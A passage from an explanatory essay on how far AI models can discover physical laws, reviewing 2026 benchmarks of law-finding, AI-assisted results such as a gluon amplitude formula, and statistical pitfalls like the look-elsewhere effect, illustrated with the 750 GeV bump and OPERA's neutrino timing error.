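Wiemann and colleagues also ran a version in which the computer placed the particles at random. The two best models did worse, so part of their success came from designing good experiments. An AI confined to text can use only the experiments that people have published. These are much better than random ones because physicists chose them to answer a question, but the AI may need to answer a different one.

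The worlds are also simpler than ours, with at most a few dozen particles and no faulty instruments. Some of their laws resemble known physics. One world, for example, has a force that weakens exponentially with distance, like the one Hideki Yukawa proposed in 1935 to explain what holds atomic nuclei together, so a model could recognise it from its training text. But the scores probably understate what current models can do, because Wiemann and colleagues used only default settings, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since the tests.

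### Noticing that something is odd

Models in DiscoverPhysics are told to look for a law. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead put models in simulated rooms with balls and boxes and told them only to explore freely and report what they learned. One of the 15 rooms followed ordinary physics, and each of the others had one altered law. In one altered room, heavier objects fell more slowly, so a ball with four times the mass of another accelerated half as fast.

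A model could push, throw and move objects in the room for up to 100 turns. It could also design and use equipment, such as a pendulum or a weighing platform. Its report counted as a discovery if it identified the altered law completely, including when the law applied, and if the recorded experiments supported every claim.

GPT-6 Astra made a discovery in seven of its 42 runs (16.7%), and the other 11 models made none. In one room, a force pushed the red ball northward, but any push or throw temporarily switched the force off. Astra was about to test a collision when the red ball started moving on its own. It postponed the test, measured the delay and worked out the rule. Gemini 3.7 Flash encountered similar behavior but continued with its original plan.

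The headline result overstates Astra's lead over the other models. Claude Opus 5 identified the correct law in 16.7% of its runs, compared with 19.0% for Astra, but the judge found adequate support in none of Claude Opus 5's reports and in 97.6% of Astra's. Astra may have been more careful. But a single unsupported claim was enough to fail a report, and Claude Opus 5 explored for twice as many turns, which gave it more to make claims about. The judge was also a model from OpenAI, and Astra itself reviewed the equipment that every model designed. Yang and colleagues don't report checking the judge against human experts, so the zero scores don't deserve much weight.

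Astra often stopped too early. It used about 40 turns on average, and raising the limit to 500 made no difference. In one room it showed that two red balls attracted each other, but not how the force changed with distance or whether it affected other red balls. When Yang and colleagues told Astra that the laws might be altered and gave it a clue for each room, it made 12 discoveries instead of seven. This fits Wolf's argument that models have trouble finding the question, but a difference of five runs could easily be chance. Even with the clue, Astra missed the law in most runs, so finding the question wasn't its only difficulty.

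Models also reported laws that didn't exist. In the room with ordinary physics, the judge rejected 36% of the reports, either for claiming an altered law or for explaining ordinary behaviour without enough evidence. One DeepSeek model inferred that a grey tile had lower friction because a ball travelled farther on it after a push, but the ball was already moving before the push. The judge rejected no reports from Astra or Claude Opus 5 for either reason, but each model explored that room only three times.

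### Without experiments

In both of these tests the models could make new measurements, so neither tests discovery from text alone. Two other tests come closer.

In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a test called SciLaws-Bench from 118 problems in six sciences, with real data and published formulas for each. In the first half of the test, a model gets a fixed set of data and looks for a formula that predicts other data better than the published ones do. GPT-6 roughly matched the best published formula on average. In the second half, Huang and colleagues added new terms to a published formula and let the model query a simulator that obeyed the altered version. GPT-6 recovered the complete formula in 42% of the problems, and in 39% of those where no model could recite the published formula beforehand. Memory therefore can't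 explain most of its success. But the model knew from the start which variables mattered, which is often the hardest thing to work out for an unknown law.

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) allowed no experiments. The models read 10 to 12 everyday descriptions of how things behave in an imaginary world, wrote down its rules, and used them to predict new cases. In one world, force is proportional to speed instead of acceleration, so an object stops as soon as nothing pushes it. Another follows Aristotle's physics, and a third has unfamiliar laws in four different areas. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro together passed 6 of 15 trials in each of the first two worlds and none of 15 in the third. In the third world, they almost always predicted correctly whether a quantity would go up or down, but often got the amount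 wrong because they reverted to ordinary physics. Of these tests, this one is the closest to finding a law from text, although Zhang had already chosen a handful of relevant observations and removed everything else.

Physicists have also extended their theories by adding what the mathematics required, which no simulated world covers. In 1970 Sheldon Glashow, John Iliopoulos and Luciano Maiani proposed a fourth type of quark, charm, because the theory with three quarks predicted certain particle decays that experimenters had hardly ever seen. The new quark cancelled the unwanted decays, and experimenters found particles containing it in 1974. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* lists charm among four ideas in the Standard Model that began as mathematical requirements, with experiments coming later. The paper's own discovery methods can't reach such ideas because those methods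 justify each new concept with a measurement. The physics papers of 1970 contained what an AI would have needed to propose charm, so this approach may be more promising for an AI with only text than fitting laws to motion.

### Finding a law and knowing that it is right

A model can also predict well without having found a law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems until it could accurately predict their future positions. They then trained it a little further to report the forces on the planets. Knowing Newton's law should have made this easy, but the model got the forces wrong. A program that searched for a formula to match the model's forces found a different nonsensical one for each sample of solar systems. The model had apparently learned many separate rules for continuing an orbit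 rather than a single law.

Vafa and colleagues' result is older and comes from a fairly small model trained only on orbits. It doesn't show that language models can only predict, because the models in DiscoverPhysics could write down laws in words and in code, and the best of them were often right. But language models still have a milder form of the same problem. GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions in DiscoverPhysics but passed fewer worlds than Claude Opus 4.7. In SciLaws-Bench, Huang and colleagues compared pairs of models on the same problem and found that the better-fitting formula was also the more scientifically sound one only 54% of the time. For one nuclear physics problem, a model's best-fitting formula included a nonexistent resonance (a peak at a particular energy).

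Models are also worse at choosing laws than at producing them. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini solve each fixed-data problem many times and then pick the best answer from groups of five. For 60% of its choices, another answer in the group was better in fit or soundness and no worse in either. Huang and colleagues also compared the formula each model submitted with the best-fitting one it had tried. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gap in fit was 0.14 for GPT-5.4-mini but only 0.03 to 0.04 for GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, so the weakness is smaller in the strongest models, at least for fit. GPT-6 was clearly better than GPT-5.5 at recovering hidden formulas, but Huang and colleagues couldn't establish that it had improved in scientific soundness.

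Zhang asked each model to review its own work at the end. In every world, the model reported no errors in at least two-thirds of the trials where its work contained one. Other copies of the model would probably miss the same errors.

These results suggest current models are already useful for proposing laws, at least when the world is simple and someone has directed them to the right data. They also suggest that a large set of proposals would include many wrong ones that the models could not identify by thinking longer. Shalyt and colleagues point out that if a model mastered invented worlds but found nothing comparable in ours, part of the obstacle might be the undiscovered laws themselves rather than the AI.

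When models did settle a question reliably, they usually did it with another experiment. In one of Yang and colleagues' rooms, a red ball turned blue and a blue ball turned red when they collided, and both changed back when they collided again. The balls could have been exchanging colours, or each could have been flipping from one colour to the other, and both explanations fitted everything Astra had seen. Astra then made two red balls collide, and they stayed red, which ruled out flipping. A model that had only read about the first two collisions could not have told which explanation was right.

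## What has AI added to physics so far?

By early December 2026, AI had helped physicists find many derived results and a few effective laws. No experiment had confirmed a fundamental law that an AI proposed.

### A formula for gluons

The best-documented derived result is a formula for gluons, the particles that carry the strong force. Four physicists and OpenAI published it in February in the preprint *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca et al., 2026).

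Physicists find the probability of each possible outcome of a particle collision by calculating its scattering amplitude. Each gluon has a helicity, plus or minus, depending on which way it spins relative to its direction of motion. Physicists had often assumed that if one gluon has minus helicity and all the others have plus, the amplitude is zero at tree level, a first approximation that leaves out quantum corrections.

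The usual argument that the amplitude is zero starts from the gluons' polarisation vectors, which describe their orientation. In the formula, each polarisation vector has to multiply another vector. For most momenta, physicists can choose the polarisation vectors so that the product of any two is zero, so a nonzero term has to pair each one with a momentum. But the tree-level diagrams for n gluons supply at most n − 2 momenta, which leaves at least two polarisation vectors without one, so every term is zero.

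Guevara and colleagues point out that this choice involves dividing by a quantity that is zero when the momenta line up in a way they call half-collinear. The argument then fails, and the amplitude can be nonzero. This alignment is impossible in ordinary space and time. It requires a mathematical space with two dimensions of time, or momenta that are complex numbers, so no particle collider could test the result directly. Theorists study such cases because they can reveal simpler ways of writing a theory.

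Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) reports that Andrew Strominger, one of the physicists, chose a problem that he and his collaborators had been unable to solve but that was clear enough to put to an AI. They had worked out the amplitudes by hand for up to six gluons, and the six-gluon expression had 32 terms. Neither they nor an earlier version of ChatGPT could find a simpler form. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified the expressions and used a pattern in them to guess a formula for any number n of gluons, in the case where the minus gluon decays into the others. The formula is a product of n − 2 factors. Apart from a standard prefactor, the amplitude is always 1, −1 or 0.

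A more powerful model inside OpenAI then spent about 12 hours on the problem, found the same formula and proved it. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) calls this a "formal proof", though a user on the forum of the Lean community (2026), which develops software for checking proofs, noted that the company doesn't explain what kind. The physicists spent a week checking the result and writing it up. They confirmed that the formula satisfies the Berends–Giele recursion, a standard method for building the amplitude for many gluons from those for fewer, and that it behaves correctly as one gluon's energy falls to zero.

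Alex Lupsasca, one of the physicists and an OpenAI employee, called this the first significant discovery in theoretical physics by an AI. *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026), from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, credits the model with the formula but notes that people identified the problem and that the idea of looking at half-collinear momenta goes back to earlier work by Edward Witten and others. Strominger said his team might have found the trick the next day, or never.

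The same team has since extended the result to gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity, in *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026). The five-graviton amplitude has 44 terms when written out in full, but reduces to a product of three short factors in one special region. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026) derives the old result that these amplitudes are zero for general momenta and cites the new work for the half-collinear exception.

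Everything the models used in the gluon problem follows from the accepted theory of the strong force. A system with only textbooks could have done the same work if it had thought of the question.

### Other derived results, and some mistakes

Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Brookhaven Physicist Teams with AI to Solve a Decades-old Physics Maze* describes an earlier example. The physicist Weiguo Yin was studying a model of magnetism in which each particle in a row can point in one of several directions, and its neighbours pull it towards conflicting arrangements. Nobody had solved the model exactly, even for three directions. In 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini-high helped him solve that case, and he extended the solution to any number of directions. Here too, a person chose the question and could check the answer with algebra.

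Such results became common in 2026. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) cites several, including a proof by Giorgio Parisi and Francesco Zamponi about how loose grains jam into a solid, and a nine-loop calculation that Anthropic's Claude carried out on its own. Each loop adds a level of quantum corrections. Sky News Arabia reports that a model also suggested to the physicist Nathaniel Craig another way to handle infinite quantities in a problem related to the Standard Model.

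OpenAI has made a bigger claim about quantum field theories, the type that includes the Standard Model. Physicists have used these theories for decades without a proof that the realistic ones are mathematically sound. According to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, the company's models produced a proof about interacting quantum field theories in four dimensions, and OpenAI gave it to a group of outside experts to check. The group had published nothing when the article was written. Even if the proof is correct, it would be a derived result, because it concerns the foundations of theories that physicists already use.

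Some AI-assisted papers have been wrong, or at least disputed. In late 2025 the physicist Stephen Hsu published a paper in *Physics Letters B* about modified versions of quantum mechanics and credited GPT-5 with its main idea. Another physicist, Jonathan Oppenheim, argued that the paper's equations tested for a different property from the one Hsu intended. If he is right, the journal's referees missed the mistake. An AI can now write such papers much faster than referees can read them.

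### Forces in a dusty plasma

The clearest example of an effective law comes from *Physics-tailored machine learning reveals unexpected physics in dusty plasmas* (2025), by Wentao Yu, Eslam Abdelaleem and colleagues at Emory University. A dusty plasma is an electrically charged gas with small solid particles floating in it, and it occurs in Saturn's rings and in laboratories. Physicists know the basic laws that govern it, but the particles disturb the gas around them, which makes the forces between particles hard to calculate.

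The Emory team swept a sheet of laser light through a plasma and filmed the particles to reconstruct their paths in three dimensions. They trained a neural network to predict each particle's acceleration, with separate parts for gas drag, outside forces such as gravity, and the forces between pairs of particles, so that they could read off each force. They did not require the forces within a pair to be equal and opposite. The network accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the measurements.

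The network found that the upper of two particles attracted the lower one, while the lower one repelled the upper. This doesn't violate Newton's laws, because the gas around the particles carries the missing momentum. Theorists had expected such an asymmetry, and the network described it accurately. The results also contradicted two common assumptions, that a particle's electric charge is simply proportional to its radius and that the distance over which the force fades doesn't depend on the particle's size. To check the network, the team used it to calculate the particles' masses in two independent ways, and the answers agreed.

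This discovery required new measurements. An AI that had read every earlier paper on dusty plasmas would have read the two mistaken assumptions many times and had little reason to doubt them. People also chose the question, built the apparatus and decided how to divide the network.

WAM's *NYU Abu Dhabi study shows AI can rediscover fundamental physics laws* (2026) reports that Aya Abdelhaq, Pellegrino Piantadosi and Fernando Quevedo gave fairly simple AI methods experimental data on particles discovered in the 1950s and 1960s. Without the mathematics physicists used at the time, the methods found organising principles behind dozens of particles. Physicists had taken decades to identify the same patterns.

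This study is closer to discovery from text, since physicists of the period published the masses, charges and other properties of new particles in journals. It suggests that an AI in the early 1960s could have found some of these patterns quickly. But the researchers already knew that the data contained patterns and which properties were worth including, and nobody knew either in the 1950s. The methods also found nothing new, so the study shows only that published tables once contained unnoticed patterns, and today's tables may not contain any.

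Shalyt and colleagues mention another effective law, a formula that uses the masses of nearby cosmic structures to predict how densely dark matter is concentrated. An AI found it by searching through possible equations, and the researchers call it a candidate. The formula describes where dark matter gathers but doesn't explain what dark matter is.

### Fifty unpublished problems

Language models' best results in physics are on problems that somebody else has set. The score of 49 out of 50 that Sky News Arabia reported comes from TheoPhysEval, a test that Suvrat Raju helped to organise. Chandra and colleagues asked specialists for problems with definite, unpublished answers that were hard to guess. A typical problem takes a world expert about a day or less. Many contributors changed part of a calculation from one of their recent papers. One problem requires the solver to find a paper about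 a five-dimensional black hole, rework its equations for four dimensions, and solve them by computer.

With web search, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the problems, at a total cost of about $116, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. Without it, both solved 46. Many of the problems depend on detailed formulas from the literature, so the models had apparently memorised much of it. Chandra and colleagues ran each model only once, so small differences in score mean little. They also can't rule out that problems leaked, because some of the experts had used AI to solve their own problems.

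GPT-6 Astra's score on 50 unpublished physics problems rose after the experts corrected errors in their own solutions. unwire.hk's *GPT-6 Astra 做未公開物理題 50 題答對 49 題兼挑出人手答案錯處* (2026) ("GPT-6 Astra gets 49 of 50 unpublished physics problems right and finds errors in human answers") reports that one of the flawed solutions was by the physicist Andreas Karch. Karch now has Astra check one of his old papers every day, and it comments on almost all of them.

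Astra missed only one problem, which no other model solved either. Unlike the rest, this problem gave a curve and asked for an equation that would produce it, which is closer to finding a law than to applying one. A single problem is weak evidence, especially since Chandra and colleagues admit that the solution involves some play on the wording of the question.

Models had seemed much worse at physics a few months earlier. The regrading study that The News International reported, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), explains part of the difference. Yale faculty and graduate researchers examined answers marked wrong on six well-known tests. In one case, a model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), where P is the weight of a ball. The official answer, √6P/18, is equal to this, but the grading program gave the model no credit. Other questions had incorrect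 official answers or left out a necessary assumption.

The experts repaired the questions they could, dropped the others, and tested the models again. GPT-5.6 Sol's average score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% on the physics questions in a test called Humanity's Last Exam, and from 32.3% to 87.5% on CritPt, a set of research-level problems. The comparisons are inexact because the first test shrank from 202 questions to 116 and CritPt from 70 to 54, and the dropped questions may have included some hard ones. But GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% on 56 of the CritPt problems before anyone changed their wording, so most of the improvement on that test came from better grading.

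Together, the two studies are strong evidence that the best models can do theoretical physics calculations about as well as specialists, and in far more fields than any one specialist knows. This makes it very plausible that a human-level AI could derive results quickly.

### What comes before the calculation

A physicist usually reaches a well-defined calculation late in a project. Chandra and colleagues describe the earlier steps as building a theory, choosing a question to answer with it, and turning that question into something one can calculate. When Einstein calculated the drift of Mercury's orbit in November 1915, he already had a theory. Current AI models could probably do that calculation in minutes, but Einstein had spent eight years developing the theory.

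In the experience of Chandra and colleagues, models are poor at the earlier steps. They rarely do well at switching from a problem that is too hard to an easier one that is just as interesting, as a good researcher would. When asked for new problems, they concentrate on details that physicists find dull. Chandra and colleagues say they can't put numbers on these impressions and that other physicists may have had different experiences. John Sous, one of the Yale researchers, expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem, however difficult, but he told The News International that interesting physics begins when people meet something confusing and build a model to explain it.

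*OpenProblemBench* (2026) collects 82 unresolved problems from mathematics and theoretical physics. It selects problems whose solutions people can check fairly easily, and supplies the background, assumptions and earlier progress for each. A high score would show that AI can solve problems that people have failed to solve, but people would still have selected the problems.

No one has yet reported a confirmed fundamental law discovered by an AI. Chandra and colleagues write that AI agents working on their own have not achieved a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. Chandrasekaran's theory of quantum gravity remains untested. Better models might produce better proposals, but a calculation can't show which of them is true. Marcela Carena, who directs the Perimeter Institute for Theoretical Physics in Canada, says in Newpost.gr's *AI στη φυσική* (2026) ("AI in physics") that a theory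 can be perfectly consistent and still not describe nature.

### From equations to predictions

Shalyt and colleagues worry that AI is moving away from this kind of theory altogether. In their account, human physics began with prediction. Ancient astronomers forecast eclipses from repeating cycles without knowing why the cycles occurred. Kepler and others later found equations that fitted the data, and Newton, Maxwell and Einstein then found principles from which such equations follow.

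Early AI programs such as BACON and Eureqa searched data for explicit equations. The most celebrated recent systems include AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and GraphCast, which forecasts the weather. Both are very accurate but give no equation that a person can read. Shalyt and colleagues attribute this change partly to AI developers learning from experience that large amounts of data and computing power usually work better than theories built in by hand.

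They think this matters because physicists make progress by finding exactly where a theory fails. Le Verrier could see that Newton's law gave the wrong rate of drift for Mercury's orbit, and Einstein could ask which assumption to give up. When a neural network makes a wrong prediction, its developers can train it further, but it has no stated assumptions for anyone to question. An AI that had learned to predict Mercury's position perfectly might never lead anyone to general relativity.

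The best reply is that this trend reflects what people have chosen to build. Shalyt and colleagues themselves say the trend isn't a universal law. A weather service wants accurate forecasts and has little use for a new principle. Researchers who wanted to understand something have designed their systems differently, as the Emory team did when it divided its network into parts for separate forces. Language models also write explicit formulas, and Shalyt and colleagues count formulas for scattering amplitudes among AI's discoveries of equations. Their historical account therefore fits AlphaFold and GraphCast better than it fits the physics that language models did in 2026.

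Some phenomena may also have no readable equations. Shalyt and colleagues suggest that simple laws exist where nature separates into scales. For example, an astronomer can calculate a planet's orbit without knowing about its atoms. Protein folding may not separate in this way, and an accurate prediction may be the best anyone can get. But they also find that no AI has yet introduced a successful new principle, whether as equations or in any other form.

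### Why mathematics has moved faster

AI has achieved much more in mathematics. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that the agents found a case in which the equations "blow up", or produce an infinite quantity. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most important open problem in mathematics, with Claude's help.

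Mathematicians can check such claims without measuring anything. A proof is correct if every step follows from the ones before it, and a computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. An AI can therefore try thousands of proofs and keep one that passes. According to The News International, this is partly why mathematics has moved faster, and physicists have only begun to use formal languages.

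AI results need checking because the models' confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right. Early in 2026 a group of mathematicians released First Proof, a set of ten unpublished research problems. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that when the organisers tried several AI systems, the systems confidently offered proofs for all ten, but only two were correct. Mathematicians could find the eight failures by reading the proofs, but a wrong theory of dark matter could be free of mathematical errors, so checking its mathematics would not be enough to rule it out.

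Derived results in physics can be checked much as mathematical results can, which probably explains why AI has done best there. The physicists could determine in a week whether the gluon formula follows from the theory of the strong force. Formal proofs help less with fundamental laws. Shalyt and colleagues point out that Lean can verify that a conclusion follows from a set of axioms, but not that physicists need different axioms.

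The Navier–Stokes result illustrates the difference. It shows that the equations can produce an infinity. But real water is made of molecules, so the equations stop describing it accurately at very small scales, before anything could become infinite.

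## Can reasoning choose between theories that fit the same data?

Reasoning can rule out many proposed laws without an experiment, because they contradict themselves or need too many special assumptions. But when the remaining laws all predict the same published results, reading can't show which is true. Philosophers call this underdetermination.

### Is the neutrino its own antiparticle?

Most particles have an antiparticle with the opposite electric charge, such as the positron for the electron. Neutrinos have no charge, so a neutrino and an antineutrino might be the same particle, but nobody knows whether they are. Neutrinos are called Majorana particles if the two are the same and Dirac particles if they are different.

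Physicists have published a huge amount on neutrino oscillation, the way neutrinos change from one type to another in flight. For the simplified case of two types, *The Physical Range of Majorana Neutrino Mixing Parameters* (2008) gives the probability that a neutrino that starts as one type will turn up as the other:

P = sin²(2θ) × sin²(Δm²L ÷ 4E)

Here θ measures how much the types mix, Δm² is the difference between the squares of the two neutrino masses, L is the distance travelled and E is the neutrino's energy. The formula uses units in which the speed of light and Planck's constant divided by 2π both equal 1. From 2006 to 2012, CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, sent a beam of muon neutrinos to a laboratory under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, 730 km away. At the beam's average energy, the formula gives each neutrino just under a 2% chance of arriving as a tau neutrino.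 This probability is the same for Dirac and Majorana neutrinos.

The Majorana theory contains extra constants, called Majorana phases, but they cancel when physicists calculate P. The calculation multiplies a factor for the neutrino's production by a factor for its detection. A Majorana phase α multiplies one factor by e^(−iα) and the other by e^(iα), and the product of these two terms is 1. *Majorana Neutrino Mixing* shows that the phases also cancel when neutrinos pass through matter, such as the earth. The likelihood ratio is therefore exactly 1, and all the published oscillation experiments provide zero bits of evidence on the question.

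This holds for the standard theory of oscillation. *Majorana CP Violation Insights from Decaying Neutrinos* (2024) finds that the phases could affect oscillations if neutrinos decayed as they travelled, but physicists have no evidence that they do.

A different kind of measurement could settle the question. In some atomic nuclei, two neutrons turn into protons at once and give off two electrons and two antineutrinos. If neutrinos are Majorana particles, one neutron can absorb the other's antineutrino as though it were a neutrino, and only the electrons come out. Physicists call this neutrinoless double beta decay. Saleh (2025) writes in *First results from LEGEND-200 on the search for neutrinoless double beta decay* that observing it would be unambiguous evidence of physics beyond the Standard Model, which doesn't allow a process to create two electrons without antineutrinos to balance them.

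So far the searches have produced only limits. *Results of the LEGEND-200 experiment* (2025) combines data from three experiments on germanium-76 and concludes, with 90% confidence, that the isotope's half-life for this decay is at least 1.9 × 10²⁶ years. KamLAND-Zen, an experiment in Japan, has reported a limit of 3.8 × 10²⁶ years for xenon-136. A kilogram of germanium-76 contains about 8 × 10²⁴ atoms, so with a half-life at the germanium limit, 35 kg would produce about one decay a year. The planned LEGEND-1000 experiment is meant to detect half-lives beyond 10²⁸ years. At that half-life, a tonne of germanium-76 would produce about one decay every two years.

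Observing neutrinoless double beta decay would show that neutrinos are Majorana particles, but a failure to observe it wouldn't rule that out, because the decay might be too rare to detect. Many theorists prefer Majorana neutrinos because they allow a neat explanation of why neutrinos are so light. An AI could weigh that argument and might reasonably put the probability that neutrinos are Majorana particles at 70% or 80%, but reading more oscillation papers would give it no reason to change that estimate.

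### The cost of many guesses

An AI could propose far more laws than physicists can, so a good fit would be weaker evidence that a law is true. Suppose copies of an AI propose a million wrong laws and test them on the same published data, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of fitting well enough to pass. About 1,000 will pass by luck. If the AI also proposed the true law and it passed, someone who picked one of the passing laws at random would have about a 1-in-1,000 chance of choosing the true one.

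The AI needs about 20 bits of evidence to offset a million equally plausible rivals, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million. The test provides about 10 bits. Another 10 would make the true law as probable as all the wrong ones together, and seven more would make it about 99% probable. Repeating the test on the same data wouldn't add evidence, because the same 1,000 laws would pass again. An independent set of data with the same threshold would eliminate all but about one of them.

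Particle physicists had this problem long before AI. They often search for a new particle by looking for a bump in a graph, where there are more collisions than expected at a particular mass. They measure the bump's size in sigmas, or standard deviations of the random noise, and by convention claim a discovery only at five sigma. Noise has about a 1 in 3.5 million chance of producing a bump that large at a given place in the graph (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026, *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*).

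Grosso and colleagues trace the argument for this rule to a 1968 survey by Arthur Rosenfeld. He estimated that the graphs physicists made each year had at least 100,000 places where a bump could appear. Noise alone would produce a four-sigma bump about three times a year, but a five-sigma bump only once in 35 years. He advised experimenters to treat anything smaller as just "a call for a repeat of the experiment".

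Physicists of the time couldn't rely on their eyes to judge a graph either. A program called GAME hid an experimenter's real graph among a hundred fakes that a computer had made by adding noise to a smooth curve. The first experimenter to try it picked out two of the fakes as significant and dismissed every other graph, including his own.

Physicists can now calculate part of this correction, which they call the look-elsewhere effect. When the ATLAS experiment at CERN found the Higgs boson in 2012, the bump in the data was 5.9 sigma when considered only at the mass where it appeared. Accounting for all the other masses they had searched lowered this to 5.1 sigma, because a bump that size was about 100 times as likely to appear somewhere in the range as at one mass chosen in advance.

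Testing a million guesses would use up most of the margin in the five-sigma rule. If the true law is certain to pass, a five-sigma test supplies about 22 bits of evidence, but singling out one law from a million takes about 20. The odds that a law that passes is the true one would therefore be only about 3.5 to 1. The AI would also have to count every law it tried, including those it dropped after a quick look. Grosso and colleagues warn that this count is hard even to define for a flexible machine-learning model, which can fit noise anywhere in the data.

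### The bump at 750 GeV

In December 2015, the ATLAS and CMS experiments reported more photon pairs than expected with a combined mass of around 750 GeV. (A GeV is a unit of energy that physicists also use for mass, and a proton is about 1 GeV.) *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019) gives the size of the bump as 3.9 sigma for ATLAS and 3.4 sigma for CMS. Correcting for the other masses each team had searched reduced these figures to about 2.1 and 1.6. But both teams had found the bump at nearly the same mass, and nothing in the Standard Model would produce it.

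Theorists began publishing explanations within days. One of them, *LHC 750 GeV Diphoton excess in a radiative seesaw model* (2015), cites others that attribute the bump to supersymmetry, a new force, a heavier relative of the Higgs boson or a D3-brane, a kind of membrane in string theory. In *A Theory of Ambulance Chasing* (2016), the physicist Mihailo Backović worked out a formula for how such surges of papers grow. He fitted it to nine recent surges by adjusting two numbers, and forecast 271 papers on the bump by June 1 and 304 by September 1, each give or take about 33. Physicists wrote about 500. The formula had fitted past surges well but underestimated this one, though Backović had allowed for the possibility that news from the experiments would upset the forecast.

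In August 2016, ATLAS and CMS presented about four times as much new data, which showed that the bump had been noise. The theorists had mostly taken care to make their explanations consistent with other published results, so checking for consistency couldn't have exposed the mistake. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder (2017) complains of an "overproduction crisis" in theoretical physics, and an AI that can write a theory in minutes could make it much worse.

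A careful reader might still have done better than the crowd. Bumps of three and four sigma had often vanished before, so it was reasonable to expect this one to vanish too, and some physicists said so at the time. But comparing the elegance of 500 explanations would not have helped the reader decide whether the bump was a real effect, and a law supported only by an anomaly deserves little more trust than the anomaly itself.

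### Neutrinos that seemed to beat light

The five-sigma rule protects physicists from noise but not from broken equipment. In September 2011, physicists running the OPERA detector at Gran Sasso announced that neutrinos from CERN were arriving about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have, which put them about 18 metres ahead over the 730 km trip. The effect was about six sigma. The team repeated the measurement that autumn with much shorter pulses of neutrinos, and Ferber (2012) reported the result as 62.1 nanoseconds in a conference talk.

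The cause was a badly connected cable. OPERA's underground clock got its time signal from a GPS receiver on the surface through an 8.3 km optical fibre. In December 2011 the team measured the signal's delay again and found it 73 nanoseconds longer than in 2006 and 2007, according to the corrected version of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011). The bad connection let too little light reach the clock's sensor, so the sensor responded late. The clock therefore ran behind and recorded each neutrino as arriving too early. A second fault, an oscillator that ran slightly fast, had partly offset this error.

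After the corrections, the neutrinos' speed agreed with the speed of light. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (2012) reports that in a new run in May 2012, the neutrinos' arrival time differed from that expected for light by 0.6 nanoseconds, with an uncertainty of about 3. In June, CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* announced that four experiments at Gran Sasso had found neutrinos travelling at the speed of light.

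No reader could have discovered the bad connection, because the physicists didn't know about it and couldn't have described it. But readers did have good reasons to doubt the result. In 1987, detectors picked up neutrinos from an exploding star about 168,000 light years away, a few hours before astronomers saw its light. At the speed OPERA reported, those neutrinos would have arrived about four years early. This argument wasn't conclusive, since CERN's neutrinos had over a thousand times more energy, and a new law might affect only high-energy neutrinos. But within about a week of the announcement, Andrew Cohen and Sheldon Glashow had calculated that neutrinos travelling faster than light would lose much of their energy on the way, which OPERA's apparently hadn't.

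An AI could have made both arguments in September 2011 and correctly concluded that the measurement was probably wrong. Finding out why it was wrong required access to the equipment and its records. Adam and colleagues describe how stored data helped date the fault. Muons from cosmic rays sometimes passed through OPERA and then through another detector, LVD, 160 metres away. Physicists compared the times recorded by the two detectors and found that the difference had suddenly changed in August 2008 and changed back in December 2011.

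### What simplicity and consistency can rule out

Reasoning can rule out some theories before anyone tests them. Daily Philosophy's *More Aristotle than Galileo* recounts Galileo's argument against Aristotle, who thought heavier objects fall faster. If he were right, a light stone and a heavy stone tied together should fall faster than the heavy stone alone, because together they weigh more. But the pair should also fall more slowly, because the light stone would hold the heavy one back. Both can't be true, so Galileo concluded that Aristotle was wrong.

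The argument gave Galileo good reason to suspect that all objects fall alike, but it can't prove that they do. A supporter of Aristotle could reply that two stones tied together are one heavier object. Researchers testing AI models have also simulated a room in which heavier balls fall more slowly, and the simulation produced no contradiction.

Modern theories face stricter requirements. They have to combine quantum theory with special relativity, reproduce a century of measurements, and give probabilities that add up to 100%. Without the Higgs boson or something like it, the Standard Model gave probabilities above 100% for certain high-energy collisions. So before physicists built the Large Hadron Collider, they could be fairly confident that it would find something, but they couldn't work out that this would be a single particle with a mass of 125 GeV.

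A preference for simple laws eliminates many more candidates. Daily Philosophy describes an experiment in which researchers dropped balls from a 35-metre bridge near Vancouver and gave the data to an AI system. The system fitted the measurements too closely and added a nonexistent force that depended on height. A stronger penalty for extra terms would probably have removed it.

Simple theories can also be wrong. In 1974 Howard Georgi and Glashow proposed SU(5), a theory that unites the strong, weak and electromagnetic forces in about the simplest way possible. It predicted that protons occasionally decay. In the 1980s, experimenters watched thousands of tonnes of water for such decays and ruled out the original version of the theory. Glashow was one of the best physicists of his generation, and the same kind of reasoning had earlier helped him predict the charm quark correctly.

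### Old measurements as tests

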